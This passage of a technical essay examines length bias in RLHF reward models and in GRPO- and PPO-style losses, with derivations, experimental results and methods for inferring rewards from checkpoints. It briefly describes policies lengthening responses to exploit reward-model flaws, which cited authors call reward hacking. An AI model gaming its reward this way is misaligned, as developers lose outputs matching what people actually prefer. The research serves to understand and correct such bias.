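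Some of that accuracy could come from qualities that are visible without the prompt, such as clear writing. Cai and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each pair twice, keeping the meaning but making the chosen response shorter in one version and longer in the other. Always picking the longer response scores 50% on this balanced test, ten points lower than on the original. The six models scored between 54% and 61%. Five of them scored two to five points lower than on the original test, and one scored almost three points higher. The models were evidently measuring something besides length, though not very well.

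Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, looked at individual choices. They sampled 50,000 pairs and had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, write two kinds of variant:

- Content-fixed variants keep the meaning and change the length, for example by adding or removing filler, repeating sentences or paraphrasing.
- Length-fixed variants keep the length and change the meaning, for example by replacing a correct detail with other information.

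A reward model scored the original pairs and variants with the same content but different lengths. If the model prefers a long response A to a short response B, but prefers B once A is cut to B's length without changing what it says, then its original choice depended on length. Kim, Oh and Lee counted a pair as biased if more than half of its variants reversed the model's choice. By this measure, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%) were biased.

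The researchers calculated that figure only from pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, where a length bias can show, so it does not mean that length decides half of all preferences. Shortening a response may also have removed some useful content, although a classifier checked the edits for changes of meaning.

The problem is worst when the better response is the shorter one. Kim, Oh and Lee took pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and selected those in which people had preferred a much shorter response. An existing reward model scored the preferred response higher in only 25% of these pairs. After further training on the edited pairs, it did so in 49%, about the 50% expected by chance. The training therefore removed the length bias on these pairs but did not enable the model to identify the better response.

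To reduce length bias, Cai and colleagues propose a response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model (Rc-BT), which learns from comparisons that keep the response fixed and vary the prompt. For example, a chosen response of 150 words is paired with the original prompt and with a version that adds a 100-word limit. The response breaks the limit, so the reward model learns to score it higher under the original prompt. For a rejected response, the added limit is one it meets, and the model learns to score it higher with the limit than without. Because both sides of each comparison contain the same response, its length alone cannot determine which side scores higher.

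Accuracy on the balanced test rose to between 70% and 73%. Cai and colleagues also used PPO to train the same small policy with different reward models. Its responses averaged 671 and 597 in length with the ordinary reward models, and 308 and 277 with the Rc-BT versions. A judge model rated the shorter responses higher in quality. Only the reward model differed, so it accounts for more than half the length of the longer responses.

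Some reward models are biased against long responses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer and a correct one. The correct answer came in a concise version, averaging 171 words, and a padded version, averaging 477. A reward model without length bias would pick the correct answer equally often in either version. An older model, based on DeBERTa, picked it more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked it less often when it was padded, so padding could make them prefer a concise wrong answer. Fein and colleagues note that the developers had curated these models' training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and suggest that such efforts can introduce the opposite bias.

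### Why the growth is steady

A small reward per token can produce a large and regular increase in length. Suppose the reward model's score is

$$r = Q + \beta L$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the response, $L$ is its length in tokens and $\beta$ is the reward for each token. Suppose also that, among the starting policy's responses to a prompt, quality is independent of length, and lengths follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

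The KL-regularised optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Because quality and length are independent, the factor for quality does not alter the distribution of lengths, which becomes

$$p_{\text{new}}(L) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(L-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{\beta L}{\lambda}\right) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(L-\mu-\beta\sigma^2/\lambda)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

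The last step completes the square. The new distribution is normal with the same variance, and its mean has risen by

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{\lambda}$$

With $\beta = 0.002$ per token, $\sigma = 100$ tokens and $\lambda = 0.1$, mean length rises by $0.002 \times 10{,}000 / 0.1 = 200$ tokens, for example from 300 to 500. A response from the new policy would be longer than one from the old policy in about 92% of pairs, although the human choices that produced $\beta$ favoured the longer response in only 60%.

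Suppose the policy gets there in 400 equal updates, each of which multiplies every response's probability by $\exp(r/40)$ and rescales. Each update adds half a token to the mean length, because the variance stays the same and each extra token still adds 0.002 to the reward. The mean is 50 tokens above its starting value after 100 updates and 200 above after 400. Over the same 400 updates, the KL divergence due to length, $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$, grows from 0.125 at update 100 to 2 at the end, so length rises as the policy moves away from where it started. Mean length would rise in a straight line across checkpoints from this run.

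With a fixed reference policy, the growth stops once the policy reaches the optimum. If the trainers then move the reference to the latest policy, as DeepSeek did repeatedly for R1-Zero, the optimum rises by another 200 tokens.

The value of $\beta$ is realistic in scale. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a standard correction that subtracts 0.001 from the reward for each unit of length. But a straight-line relation between length and reward is a simplification. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2026) found it necessary to model the relation as a curve, and length would grow more slowly where the curve flattens.

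The example's result also depends on the normal distribution, and real lengths can have a much longer tail. If the probability of the end token were 1 in 500 at every position, the probability of a given length would fall by about 0.2% with each additional token. The reward in the example multiplies that probability by about 1.02 per token, which more than cancels the decline. The optimal policy would then put most of its probability near the length cap, however high the cap was.

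Real runs can also stop far short of the optimum, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt and scores each one against the others. In their strongest setting, they subtracted 0.08 reward points per token, with a KL strength of 0.02. Even if lengths had a standard deviation of only 20 tokens, the formula would predict a fall of 1,600 tokens. Mean length was 204 tokens without the penalty and 170 with it. A response cannot have negative length, very short ones probably lost quality points, and 600 steps may have been too few to reach the optimum.

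### Growth from rewarding something else

If quality and length are not independent, length can increase even when $\beta$ is zero. Lamparth and colleagues give the optimum for any number of normally distributed features. For quality and length it implies

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta\sigma^2 + \operatorname{Cov}(Q, L)}{\lambda}$$

The covariance measures how much quality and length vary together among the starting policy's responses. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 reward points and a correlation of 0.5 with length. The covariance is then $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 100 = 10$, so mean length rises by 100 tokens even with no reward for length. This happens because training makes good responses more probable, and good responses tend to be longer.

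Rewarding other features can shorten responses. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to posts about a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A reward that favoured endorsement would tend to shorten responses to these posts.

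A reward model biased towards length need not make a policy's responses longer. When Kim, Oh and Lee trained a policy with PPO on their biased reward model, its average response length on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, was 2,061 before training and 2,048 after. Training on two corrected reward models gave averages of 1,072 and 1,118. An observer comparing the policy before and after the biased training would have found no sign of a reward for length, even though the reward model strongly favoured long responses.

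Average length also fell under the corrected reward models. According to the formula, it would have stayed near 2,061 if the reward had ignored length and quality had been independent of length. The corrected models must therefore have penalised length or rewarded something more common in short responses.

### Doubling the length of Qwen3-8B's responses

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case of growth. They trained two chat models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with their separate reasoning mode switched off. A reward model compared each response with a reference response, and a logistic function turned the difference into a reward between 0 and 1. Training lasted 400 steps, with eight responses per prompt and a weak KL penalty of 0.001.

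One run used ordinary GRPO. The other used GR3 (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), which multiplies the reward $R$ of each response by a factor that falls with its length:

$$\hat{R} = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the response, $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the eight responses, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the discount. Under GR3, a response whose reward is near zero gains almost nothing from being shorter, whereas subtracting a fixed amount per token would let a policy gain reward by writing short, bad responses.

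Li and colleagues tested the results on Arena-Hard-Auto, where a judge model compares responses to difficult chat prompts, and on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval win rates include a statistical adjustment for length, but the Arena-Hard-Auto scores do not.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Mean tokens | AlpacaEval win rate | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
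| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's responses on Arena-Hard-Auto, and Li and colleagues report that length grew throughout training. With GR3, length rose at first and then fell back, finishing seven tokens above where it began, and the score was slightly higher than with ordinary GRPO. The improvement therefore didn't require the extra tokens. For Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 40.1 to 33.9 while raising the unadjusted Arena-Hard-Auto score by 19 points.

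The discount that prevented the growth was tiny. For chat, $\alpha$ was 0.00133, so a response of twice the average length lost only about 0.13% more of its reward than one of average length. This can still matter because GRPO divides each response's lead over the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If all eight responses have nearly the same reward, a difference of a thousandth can determine which of them the update makes more probable. The amount of growth is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the training signal rewards each token.

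Li and colleagues attribute the growth to length bias in the reward model, but they did not measure that bias with pairs of responses that had the same content and different lengths. Fein and colleagues tested the same reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and four others on mathematics, where several of the newer models penalised padding. The two results are compatible because a reward model can favour length in chat and penalise it in mathematics. The GR3 experiment does not rule out that part of the growth came from the loss.

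### What the observer would get right and wrong

Suppose an observer compares the first and last checkpoints of the invented run, in which mean length rose from 300 to 500 tokens with a standard deviation of 100. The log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a given length rises by $200/10{,}000 = 0.02$ per token. Multiplying by $\lambda = 0.1$ gives a reward of 0.002 per token, which equals $\beta$ in the reward model.

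The observer is right to infer a preference for length, because the learner's true reward contains one. The developers, however, wanted responses that people would prefer, not longer responses as such, and used the reward model as a substitute for people's judgement. Li and colleagues describe the growth in length under ordinary GRPO as reward hacking, meaning that the policy raised its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward.

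In the run where length rose only because it covaried with quality, the same calculation would also get the signal wrong. Mean length rose by 100 tokens, so an observer who measured only length would infer a reward of 0.001 per token, when the true reward per token was zero. An observer who could also measure quality would avoid this error, because the log-ratio would not depend on length among responses of equal quality.

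Analyzing the checkpoints alone could not reveal what the developers wanted, because their intentions affected the updates only through the scores. If the developers had deliberately added a reward of 0.002 per token, the run would produce the same policies as one whose reward model had learned that rate by accident. The observer would need other evidence, such as the instructions given to the human raters or the developers' own account. For example, DeepSeek matched response lengths in its helpfulness data, which shows that the company did not want length itself to earn reward.

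The observer could also pad a response with filler and have both the reward model and human raters compare it with the original. If the reward model scores the padded version higher but the raters prefer the original, the reward model is rewarding length that people do not want. If the raters also prefer the padded version, the preference for length comes from the raters themselves, though developers can still decide not to train for it.

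Another check is to do a second training run with a length discount. In the GR3 experiment, the judge's quality scores did not depend on the extra tokens. If the scores had dropped when length stayed level, the observer would have had reason to think that the longer responses contained something the developers valued.

### Whether people want fuller answers

A reward model that scores longer responses higher may be partly accurate rather than biased, since people often have good reasons to prefer them. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* acknowledges that thorough explanations with supporting evidence usually earn higher ratings than brief, vague ones, and leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* argues that the preferred length depends on the question, and that earlier corrections for length bias made reward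 models less accurate by ignoring this.

Removing length from the reward can do harm. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, and the model expressed more confidence in its answers. They attribute this to the penalty discouraging hedging, which takes words, and to reward models scoring unhedged answers highly. They also argue that, in general, one cannot tell from preference data alone which part of the association between length and preference is spurious.

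A preference for fuller answers up to a point would not justify a constant reward per token. Suppose people's ideal response is 400 tokens long, and their satisfaction falls with the square of the distance from that length. The starting policy's responses average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, and at 300 tokens each extra token adds 0.002 to satisfaction. The best straight-line fit to these responses has the same slope, so a reward model that can only learn a straight line would still predict satisfaction with them fairly well.

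With $\lambda = 0.1$, training on the straight-line reward raises the average response length to 500 tokens, which people like exactly as much as 300. Training on the curved reward raises it to about 367 tokens, and no amount of further training would take it past 400. Early in training, both rewards lengthen responses and people like the results better. Later, responses keep lengthening at the same rate under the straight-line reward but level off under the curved one.

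The shape of the growth is therefore some evidence about which reward is causing it. An observer could also compare growth across prompts. If people want detail only where it helps, responses to questions with a one-line answer should stay short while others grow. A constant reward per token would lengthen responses to any prompt for which the starting policy's response lengths varied, including prompts that need no more detail.

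Ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-8B looks more like the constant reward, since length kept growing for all 400 steps. The GR3 run reached a higher score at almost the starting length, which suggests that 1,171 tokens was already enough for those prompts. But the judge was a language model, so the result does not show how much detail human readers would have wanted.

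## How the training loss can lengthen responses without any reward for length

Li and colleagues could not rule out that the loss caused part of the length growth in their chat runs. A loss can lengthen responses even when the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, because it determines how much each token in a response counts in an update. The best-known example is a division in the loss of GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

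### What dividing by length does

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses and computes an advantage for each one, which is how much better or worse it scored than the group average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ receives the same advantage. Leaving out the KL penalty, GRPO then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{t=1}^{m_i}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]$$

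Here $m_i$ is the length of response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Clipping removes any gain from moving this ratio far from 1. At the start of an update every ratio equals 1, so each token has weight $A_i/m_i$ (leaving out the factor $1/G$, which is the same for all tokens).

If half the group is right, right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong answers −1. The loss divides each answer's advantage by its length, so the update pushes down each token of a 100-token wrong answer with weight 0.01, and each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer with weight 0.001. Among right answers, the division favours short ones, since the update pushes up each token of a 100-token answer ten times as strongly as each token of a 1,000-token answer.

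Liu and colleagues identified this as a length bias in the loss. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that the argument is incomplete, because a longer response has a larger divisor but also more tokens to add up. They are right that the weight per token doesn't by itself determine whether the loss lengthens responses. That depends on how the update treats the end token compared with all the others.

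The two wrong answers in the earlier example contain 1,100 tokens in total, two of which are end tokens. Making an end token less probable lengthens future responses. Making any other token less probable shortens them slightly, because some of the lost probability goes to the end token. If every token had the same weight, and the model stopped with probability 2 in 1,100 at every position, the two effects would cancel exactly. But GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so the end tokens have 0.011 of a total weight of 2, or 0.55%, although they make up only 0.18% of the tokens. The update therefore discourages stopping about three times as strongly as it would if the effects cancelled, and wrong answers get longer.

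For any set of wrong answers, the net pressure to keep writing is proportional to

$$\operatorname{mean}\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\right) - \frac{1}{\operatorname{mean}(m)}$$

This expression is zero if all the wrong answers have the same length and positive otherwise. Liu and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds despite the objection, at least in this simple model. For right answers, the same expression gives the pressure to stop sooner.

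### Why growth should be strongest while most answers are wrong

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Balanced Aggregation* that under GRPO the right and wrong answers to a prompt carry equal total weight in the update, even when most of the answers are wrong. If 14 of 16 answers are wrong, each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38 and each right one has +2.65, so each side adds up to 5.3 in magnitude.

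The two pressures would cancel at any accuracy if right and wrong answers had the same distribution of lengths and the model could not tell them apart while writing. But the text often differs. For example, a wrong answer may have run into a contradiction, while a right one has reached a tidy result. Training can then make the model less likely to stop after a contradiction and more likely to stop after a tidy result, which lengthens wrong answers and shortens right ones.

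The effect on average length depends on whether right or wrong answers are more common. Suppose both average 500 tokens, and an update lengthens wrong answers by 1% and shortens right ones by 1%. The overall average rises by 3 tokens if 80% of answers are wrong, and falls by 3 if only 20% are.

The size of the update also depends on the share of wrong answers, $f$. It is proportional to $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, which is zero when all the answers are wrong, because every response then equals the group average. Multiplying this by the balance between wrong and right gives a growth rate proportional to

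$$\sqrt{f(1-f)}\,(2f-1)$$

which peaks when about 85% of answers are wrong. So the division should lengthen responses most when the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds, and should shorten them once it mostly succeeds. The calculation assumes that equal pressures cause equal percentage changes. An optimiser that compensated for how rarely the model meets each kind of text would change the rarer kind more, and the average could then stay level.

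Rewarding correctness also affects length whenever correct and incorrect answers differ in length, with or without the division. *Cliff* (2026) argues that GRPO encourages longer responses only when the correct ones are longer than the incorrect ones. This follows if a single tendency to stop determines the length of both kinds of answer, but not if training can adjust the two lengths separately.

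The division can also discourage long outputs in a task that needs them. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model trained to find objects in crowded images. A good response listing about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while a poor one that stops early may be a tenth as long, so each of its tokens counts ten times as much. Early in training, the shorter responses were also more likely to have a positive advantage. Together, these effects pushed the model towards listing fewer objects.

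### Removing the division

Liu and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the loss. Their version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of by each response's length. It also omits the division of the advantage by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right.

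"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which corrects the loss, by training a small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with each. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. In both runs, response length rose along with the reward. Length kept rising under GRPO after the reward had begun to level off, but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, incorrect responses were substantially shorter after training with Dr. GRPO. In a similar comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra training on mathematical text, length and accuracy rose together under GRPO, and Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length.

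The correction therefore leaves the growth that accompanied rising reward, as one would expect if longer reasoning helps the model find answers. It removes the late growth, which came when the reward was barely improving. An observer looking for a preference would probably have found that late growth the most persuasive evidence, since length was then the only thing still changing much.

Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the division by length. Removing the standard deviation reduces the weight of very hard questions, which may have the longest answers. A run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model also cannot show how much the loss contributed to the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model trained for thousands of steps.

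Liu and colleagues found that five popular open-source implementations of PPO also divide the loss by response length, as GRPO does, although PPO's published objective does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length, so averaging over tokens is harmless.

### Problems the model never solves

If every response to a problem fails, all earn the same reward, so any change in length must have another cause. Fatemi and colleagues created this situation by using PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on four olympiad problems that it had never solved in extensive sampling. They capped responses at 20,000 tokens, and every response earned −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell.

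Their explanation concerns how PPO spreads a final reward over the tokens before it. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, and the surprise $R$ is the difference between the actual reward and the prediction made just before the end. The last token receives the whole of $R$, the one before it receives $R$ times a decay factor $d$, the one before that $Rd^2$, and so on, plus small corrections. (The factor is usually written λ, and 0.95 is a common value.) The shares add up to about $R/(1-d)$, and averaging over $T$ tokens gives a loss of roughly

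$$-\frac{R}{T(1-d)}$$

With $R=-0.5$ and $d=0.95$, a failed response has a loss of 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000 tokens. When the response succeeds, the loss is negative, so a shorter response has a lower loss.

The formula makes the loss fall when responses lengthen for any reason, so the link between falling loss and growing length is weaker evidence than Fatemi and colleagues suggest. They treat it as direct evidence that minimising the loss drives the growth. The constant reward is better evidence for this, because it rules out the possibility that longer responses were scoring higher.

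The decay factor may also lengthen responses without the division by response length. The end token of a failed response receives the full penalty, while tokens more than about a hundred places earlier receive almost none. The update therefore discourages stopping much more than continuing. Replacing the response length with a constant, as Dr. GRPO does, would not remove this effect. The effect should fade as the second network learns to predict failure, because $R$ then approaches zero. Fatemi and colleagues' theorem assumes that $R$ keeps the sign of the reward.

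GRPO instead shortened responses when Fatemi and colleagues used it on four unsolvable problems from the same benchmark. Every advantage was zero, so the loss contained only the KL penalty. Responses quickly fell to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short responses incur a smaller penalty. An observer could have inferred a preference for long responses from the PPO run and for short ones from the GRPO run, although within each run every response received the same reward.

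In a further experiment, Fatemi and colleagues used problems that the model could sometimes solve. They chose three sets of four problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with average success rates before training of 37.5%, 25% and 16%. Responses became shorter as accuracy improved on all three sets, under both PPO and GRPO.

On the hardest set, 84% of answers were wrong at the start, almost exactly the share at which the calculation above predicts the strongest growth. Responses got shorter instead, probably because the starting model's correct answers on this exam were already much shorter, averaging 7,462 tokens against 14,269 for incorrect ones. Making correct answers more probable shortened the average, and this evidently outweighed any lengthening from the division. The share of wrong answers is therefore a poor predictor of growth unless right and wrong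 answers have similar lengths.

### The same division, with shrinking responses

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, studied GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), which uses GRPO's advantages but computes one probability ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/m_i}$$

GSPO multiplies each advantage by this ratio, with clipping, and averages over the group. The only division by length is in the ratio's exponent. Because of it, the derivative of $\log s_i$ is the sum of the derivatives of the tokens' log-probabilities divided by $m_i$, so each token again has a weight proportional to $A_i/m_i$.

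Because of the exponent, $s_i$ also doesn't show how much the probability of the whole response has changed. If each token has become 1% more probable, $s_i$ is 1.01 for a response of any length. But the whole response is about 2.7 times as probable as before if it has 100 tokens, and about 21,000 times as probable if it has 1,000. *ReSPO* (2026) identifies this as a length-dependent bias, because two such responses receive the same weight.

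Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, with GRPO and with GSPO, keeping everything else the same. Responses grew longer under GRPO, but their length collapsed under GSPO. They attribute the collapse to clipping. GSPO clips entire responses, so it discards many more tokens than GRPO, and the clipping limits they used discarded more wrong responses than right ones. The right responses then dominated the update, and dividing the loss by response length favours shorter responses when they are right. They argue that right and wrong responses roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias has little effect there.

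The training data also affected response length. With the same GSPO loss, responses became much shorter when the model trained on a collection of science and chart questions, but grew longer when the researchers added 17,000 harder mathematics problems.

To remove the bias, Liu, Yin and colleagues multiplied each response's term in the loss by the response's length, and called the result LUSPO, the length-unbiased version of GSPO. The table compares the two losses on two text models. Lengths are averages on validation problems, and the other columns give accuracy on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

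| Model | Loss | Mean tokens | 2024 accuracy | 2025 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Removing the division made responses at least 50% longer here, whereas in the Dr. GRPO experiment it curbed their growth. The direction of the effect depends on whether right or wrong responses dominate the update, which clipping, accuracy and the data all influence.

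The reward in these runs subtracted up to 0.3 points as a response approached the length cap. For the text models, this penalty began at 28,672 tokens, far above the averages in the table, and it applied equally under both losses, so it cannot explain the difference in length between them.

### Why no loss avoids the problem entirely

Dr. GRPO and LUSPO give every token the same weight however long the response is. This matches the gradient of expected reward, but it gives long responses more influence in total. A 1,000-token answer contributes ten times as many terms to the update as a 100-token one with the same advantage. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, averages over all the tokens in a group. Zeng, Huang and colleagues show that the correct responses taken as a whole, and likewise the incorrect ones, then count in proportion to their average length. In their runs, incorrect responses were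 usually longer, so they dominated. They found that averaging over all tokens generally worked better for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while averaging within each response first, as GRPO does, was more stable for Qwen3-1.7B.

In July 2026, Ding and colleagues argued in *On the impossibility of unbiased and length-invariant policy optimization with outcome rewards* that when the reward arrives only at the end of a response, no method can both follow the true gradient of expected reward and be neutral with respect to length. Their argument depends on assumptions about which policies the model can represent.

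A formula from Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, shows what the conflict looks like for division by length. Let $\bar r$ be the expected reward, $H$ the average of $1/m$, and $C$ the covariance between $1/m$ and the reward. If we leave aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the expected update is

$$F = H\,\nabla \bar r + \nabla C$$

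The term $H\,\nabla \bar r$ points toward higher reward, and the other term points toward higher covariance between a response being short and being correct. A policy can raise that covariance by making its correct responses shorter or its incorrect ones longer, the pattern Liu and colleagues described.

Schwab also shows that the extra term can make the model worse. Suppose a policy fails 10% of the time in 100 steps, succeeds 10% of the time in a single step, and succeeds 80% of the time in 100 steps. The expected update favours the quick success so strongly that it lowers the probability of the slow one, and the failure rate rises. This happens only if the slow success takes at least 33 times as many steps as the quick one.

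The harm can be temporary. In a larger simulated task that Schwab built to show the effect, success with the length-divided update fell from 0.855 to 0.851 over the first 512 attempts. After 8,192 attempts it had reached 0.971, compared with 0.955 for the update without the division. A loss that departs from the reward gradient can still train a good model, so an observer could not infer from good final performance that the updates had followed the reward.

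### What an observer reads from the updates

To infer a reward from parameter changes with the method of Ramponi and colleagues, the observer first takes each candidate feature, such as correctness or length, and computes the direction in parameter space that would increase it fastest. If $g_c$ and $g_\ell$ are these gradients for correctness and length, $\Delta_t$ is the observed change at step $t$, and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate, the method chooses the weights that minimise

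$$\sum_t \big\lVert \Delta_t - \alpha_t\,(\omega_c\, g_{c,t} + \omega_\ell\, g_{\ell,t}) \big\rVert^2$$

This is an ordinary regression of parameter changes on feature gradients. It has a unique solution unless the two gradients always line up.

Suppose the trainers reward only correctness, but the loss also lengthens responses, so the actual change is $\alpha_t(g_{c,t} + b\,g_{\ell,t})$. The regression then returns $\omega_c = 1$ and $\omega_\ell = b$.

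For example, suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is (1, 0.5) for correctness and (0, 2) for length, measured in hundreds of tokens. With $b = 0.2$ and a learning rate of 1, the parameters move by (1, 0.9). The only weights that reproduce this change are 1 for correctness and 0.2 for length. The observer would conclude that 100 extra tokens are worth a fifth of a correct answer, although the trainers never rewarded length. The fit leaves no error that could reveal the mistake, and more data would only make the observer more confident.

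Ramponi and colleagues' method does not require the observer to know the learning rates or see the parameters. It can first fit a policy to the learner's behaviour at each stage, then alternate between estimating the learning rates and the reward weights. But a learning rate only changes the size of a step, so estimating it cannot account for a change in the step's direction.

The method did well in tests even when its assumption about the learner was wrong. In a grid world with five kinds of region, it recovered the reward weights of learners that used Q-learning and other methods not based on gradients. In two simulated robot tasks with a PPO learner, it found rewards good enough to train a new agent, though training on one of them was slower. None of these tests included a feature like response length, which an update rule can change even when the reward doesn't depend on it.

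Under GRPO, by the calculation above, the extra term tends to lengthen responses while most are wrong and to shorten them once most are right, so it is not a fixed multiple of the length gradient. An observer who fitted early and late steps separately might therefore infer a preference for longer responses early on and for shorter ones later. A fixed reward that is a weighted sum of the features would give the same weights throughout, so drifting weights suggest that the model of the learner is wrong. They do not show which part is wrong, because a reward that favoured responses of about 400 tokens could produce a similar drift.

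### The same error in log-ratios

An observer who can read the models' probabilities might instead use the formula of Rafailov and colleagues, which sets the reward equal to $\lambda$ times the log-ratio of two policies, plus a constant for each prompt. If the loss effectively multiplies each response's probability by $\exp((r + bm)/\lambda)$, where $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula returns $r + bm$. It therefore gives length the weight $b$, as the regression did.

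If a quarter of the answers are right and correctness is unrelated to length, the advantages without dividing by the standard deviation are +0.75 for right answers and −0.25 for wrong ones. With division by length, an idealised update multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(A/m)$, where $A$ is its advantage and $m$ is its length. When $\lambda = 1$, the log-ratio is both the change in the policy and the inferred reward.

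| Response | Inferred reward | Inferred reward × length |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | 0.0075 | 0.75 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 0.00075 | 0.75 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.00025 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0025 | −0.25 |

The inferred reward is higher for long wrong answers than for short wrong ones, but lower for long right answers than for short right ones. Looking only at wrong answers would therefore suggest a preference for length, and looking only at right answers would suggest the opposite. If we average over both at each length, the values cancel because there are three wrong answers for every right one.

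A constant reward for each token would favour longer responses whether the answer was right or wrong. If an observer who can check the answers finds that training favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones, that suggests the loss divides by length. However, a reward for brief solutions and for persistence after an error would produce the same pattern.

### Modelling the actual update rule

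To correct this error, the observer calculates the change GRPO would have made for each candidate reward, including its division by length, and keeps the candidate whose predicted change best matches the observed one. In the idealised example, it is enough to multiply each log-ratio by the response's length. The last column of the table shows the results, which are 0.75 for every right answer and −0.25 for every wrong answer, so the spurious preference disappears.

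The correction introduces an error if the observer assumes the wrong normalization rule. Suppose the run divided the loss by a constant 1,000, as a Dr. GRPO run might. The log-ratio is then 0.00075 for every right answer, whatever its length. Multiplying by length gives 0.075 for a right answer of 100 tokens and 0.75 for one of 1,000, so the correction creates an apparent preference for long right answers.

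In a real run, the observer would also need to know the clipping limits, the optimiser, how the trainers scaled the advantages, and any penalty near the length cap. Saved checkpoints may be hundreds of updates apart, and the observer would have to reconstruct what happened in between. A published description of the algorithm might not be enough, because the standard PPO formula omits the division by length that Liu and colleagues found in all five codebases.

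Training with random rewards seems to be a way to measure the effect of the loss directly, because random rewards carry no information about which responses are better. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems and found that algorithms that follow an unbiased estimate of the reward gradient left the model's performance unchanged. They attribute unexpected changes in performance under PPO and GRPO to shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation.

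A control with random rewards, however, would miss the bias from dividing by length, which appears only when the reward is not random. Under a random reward, answers marked right and wrong are the same kind of text with the same distribution of lengths, so the pressures on them cancel. In Schwab's formula, both the reward gradient and the covariance are then zero for every policy.

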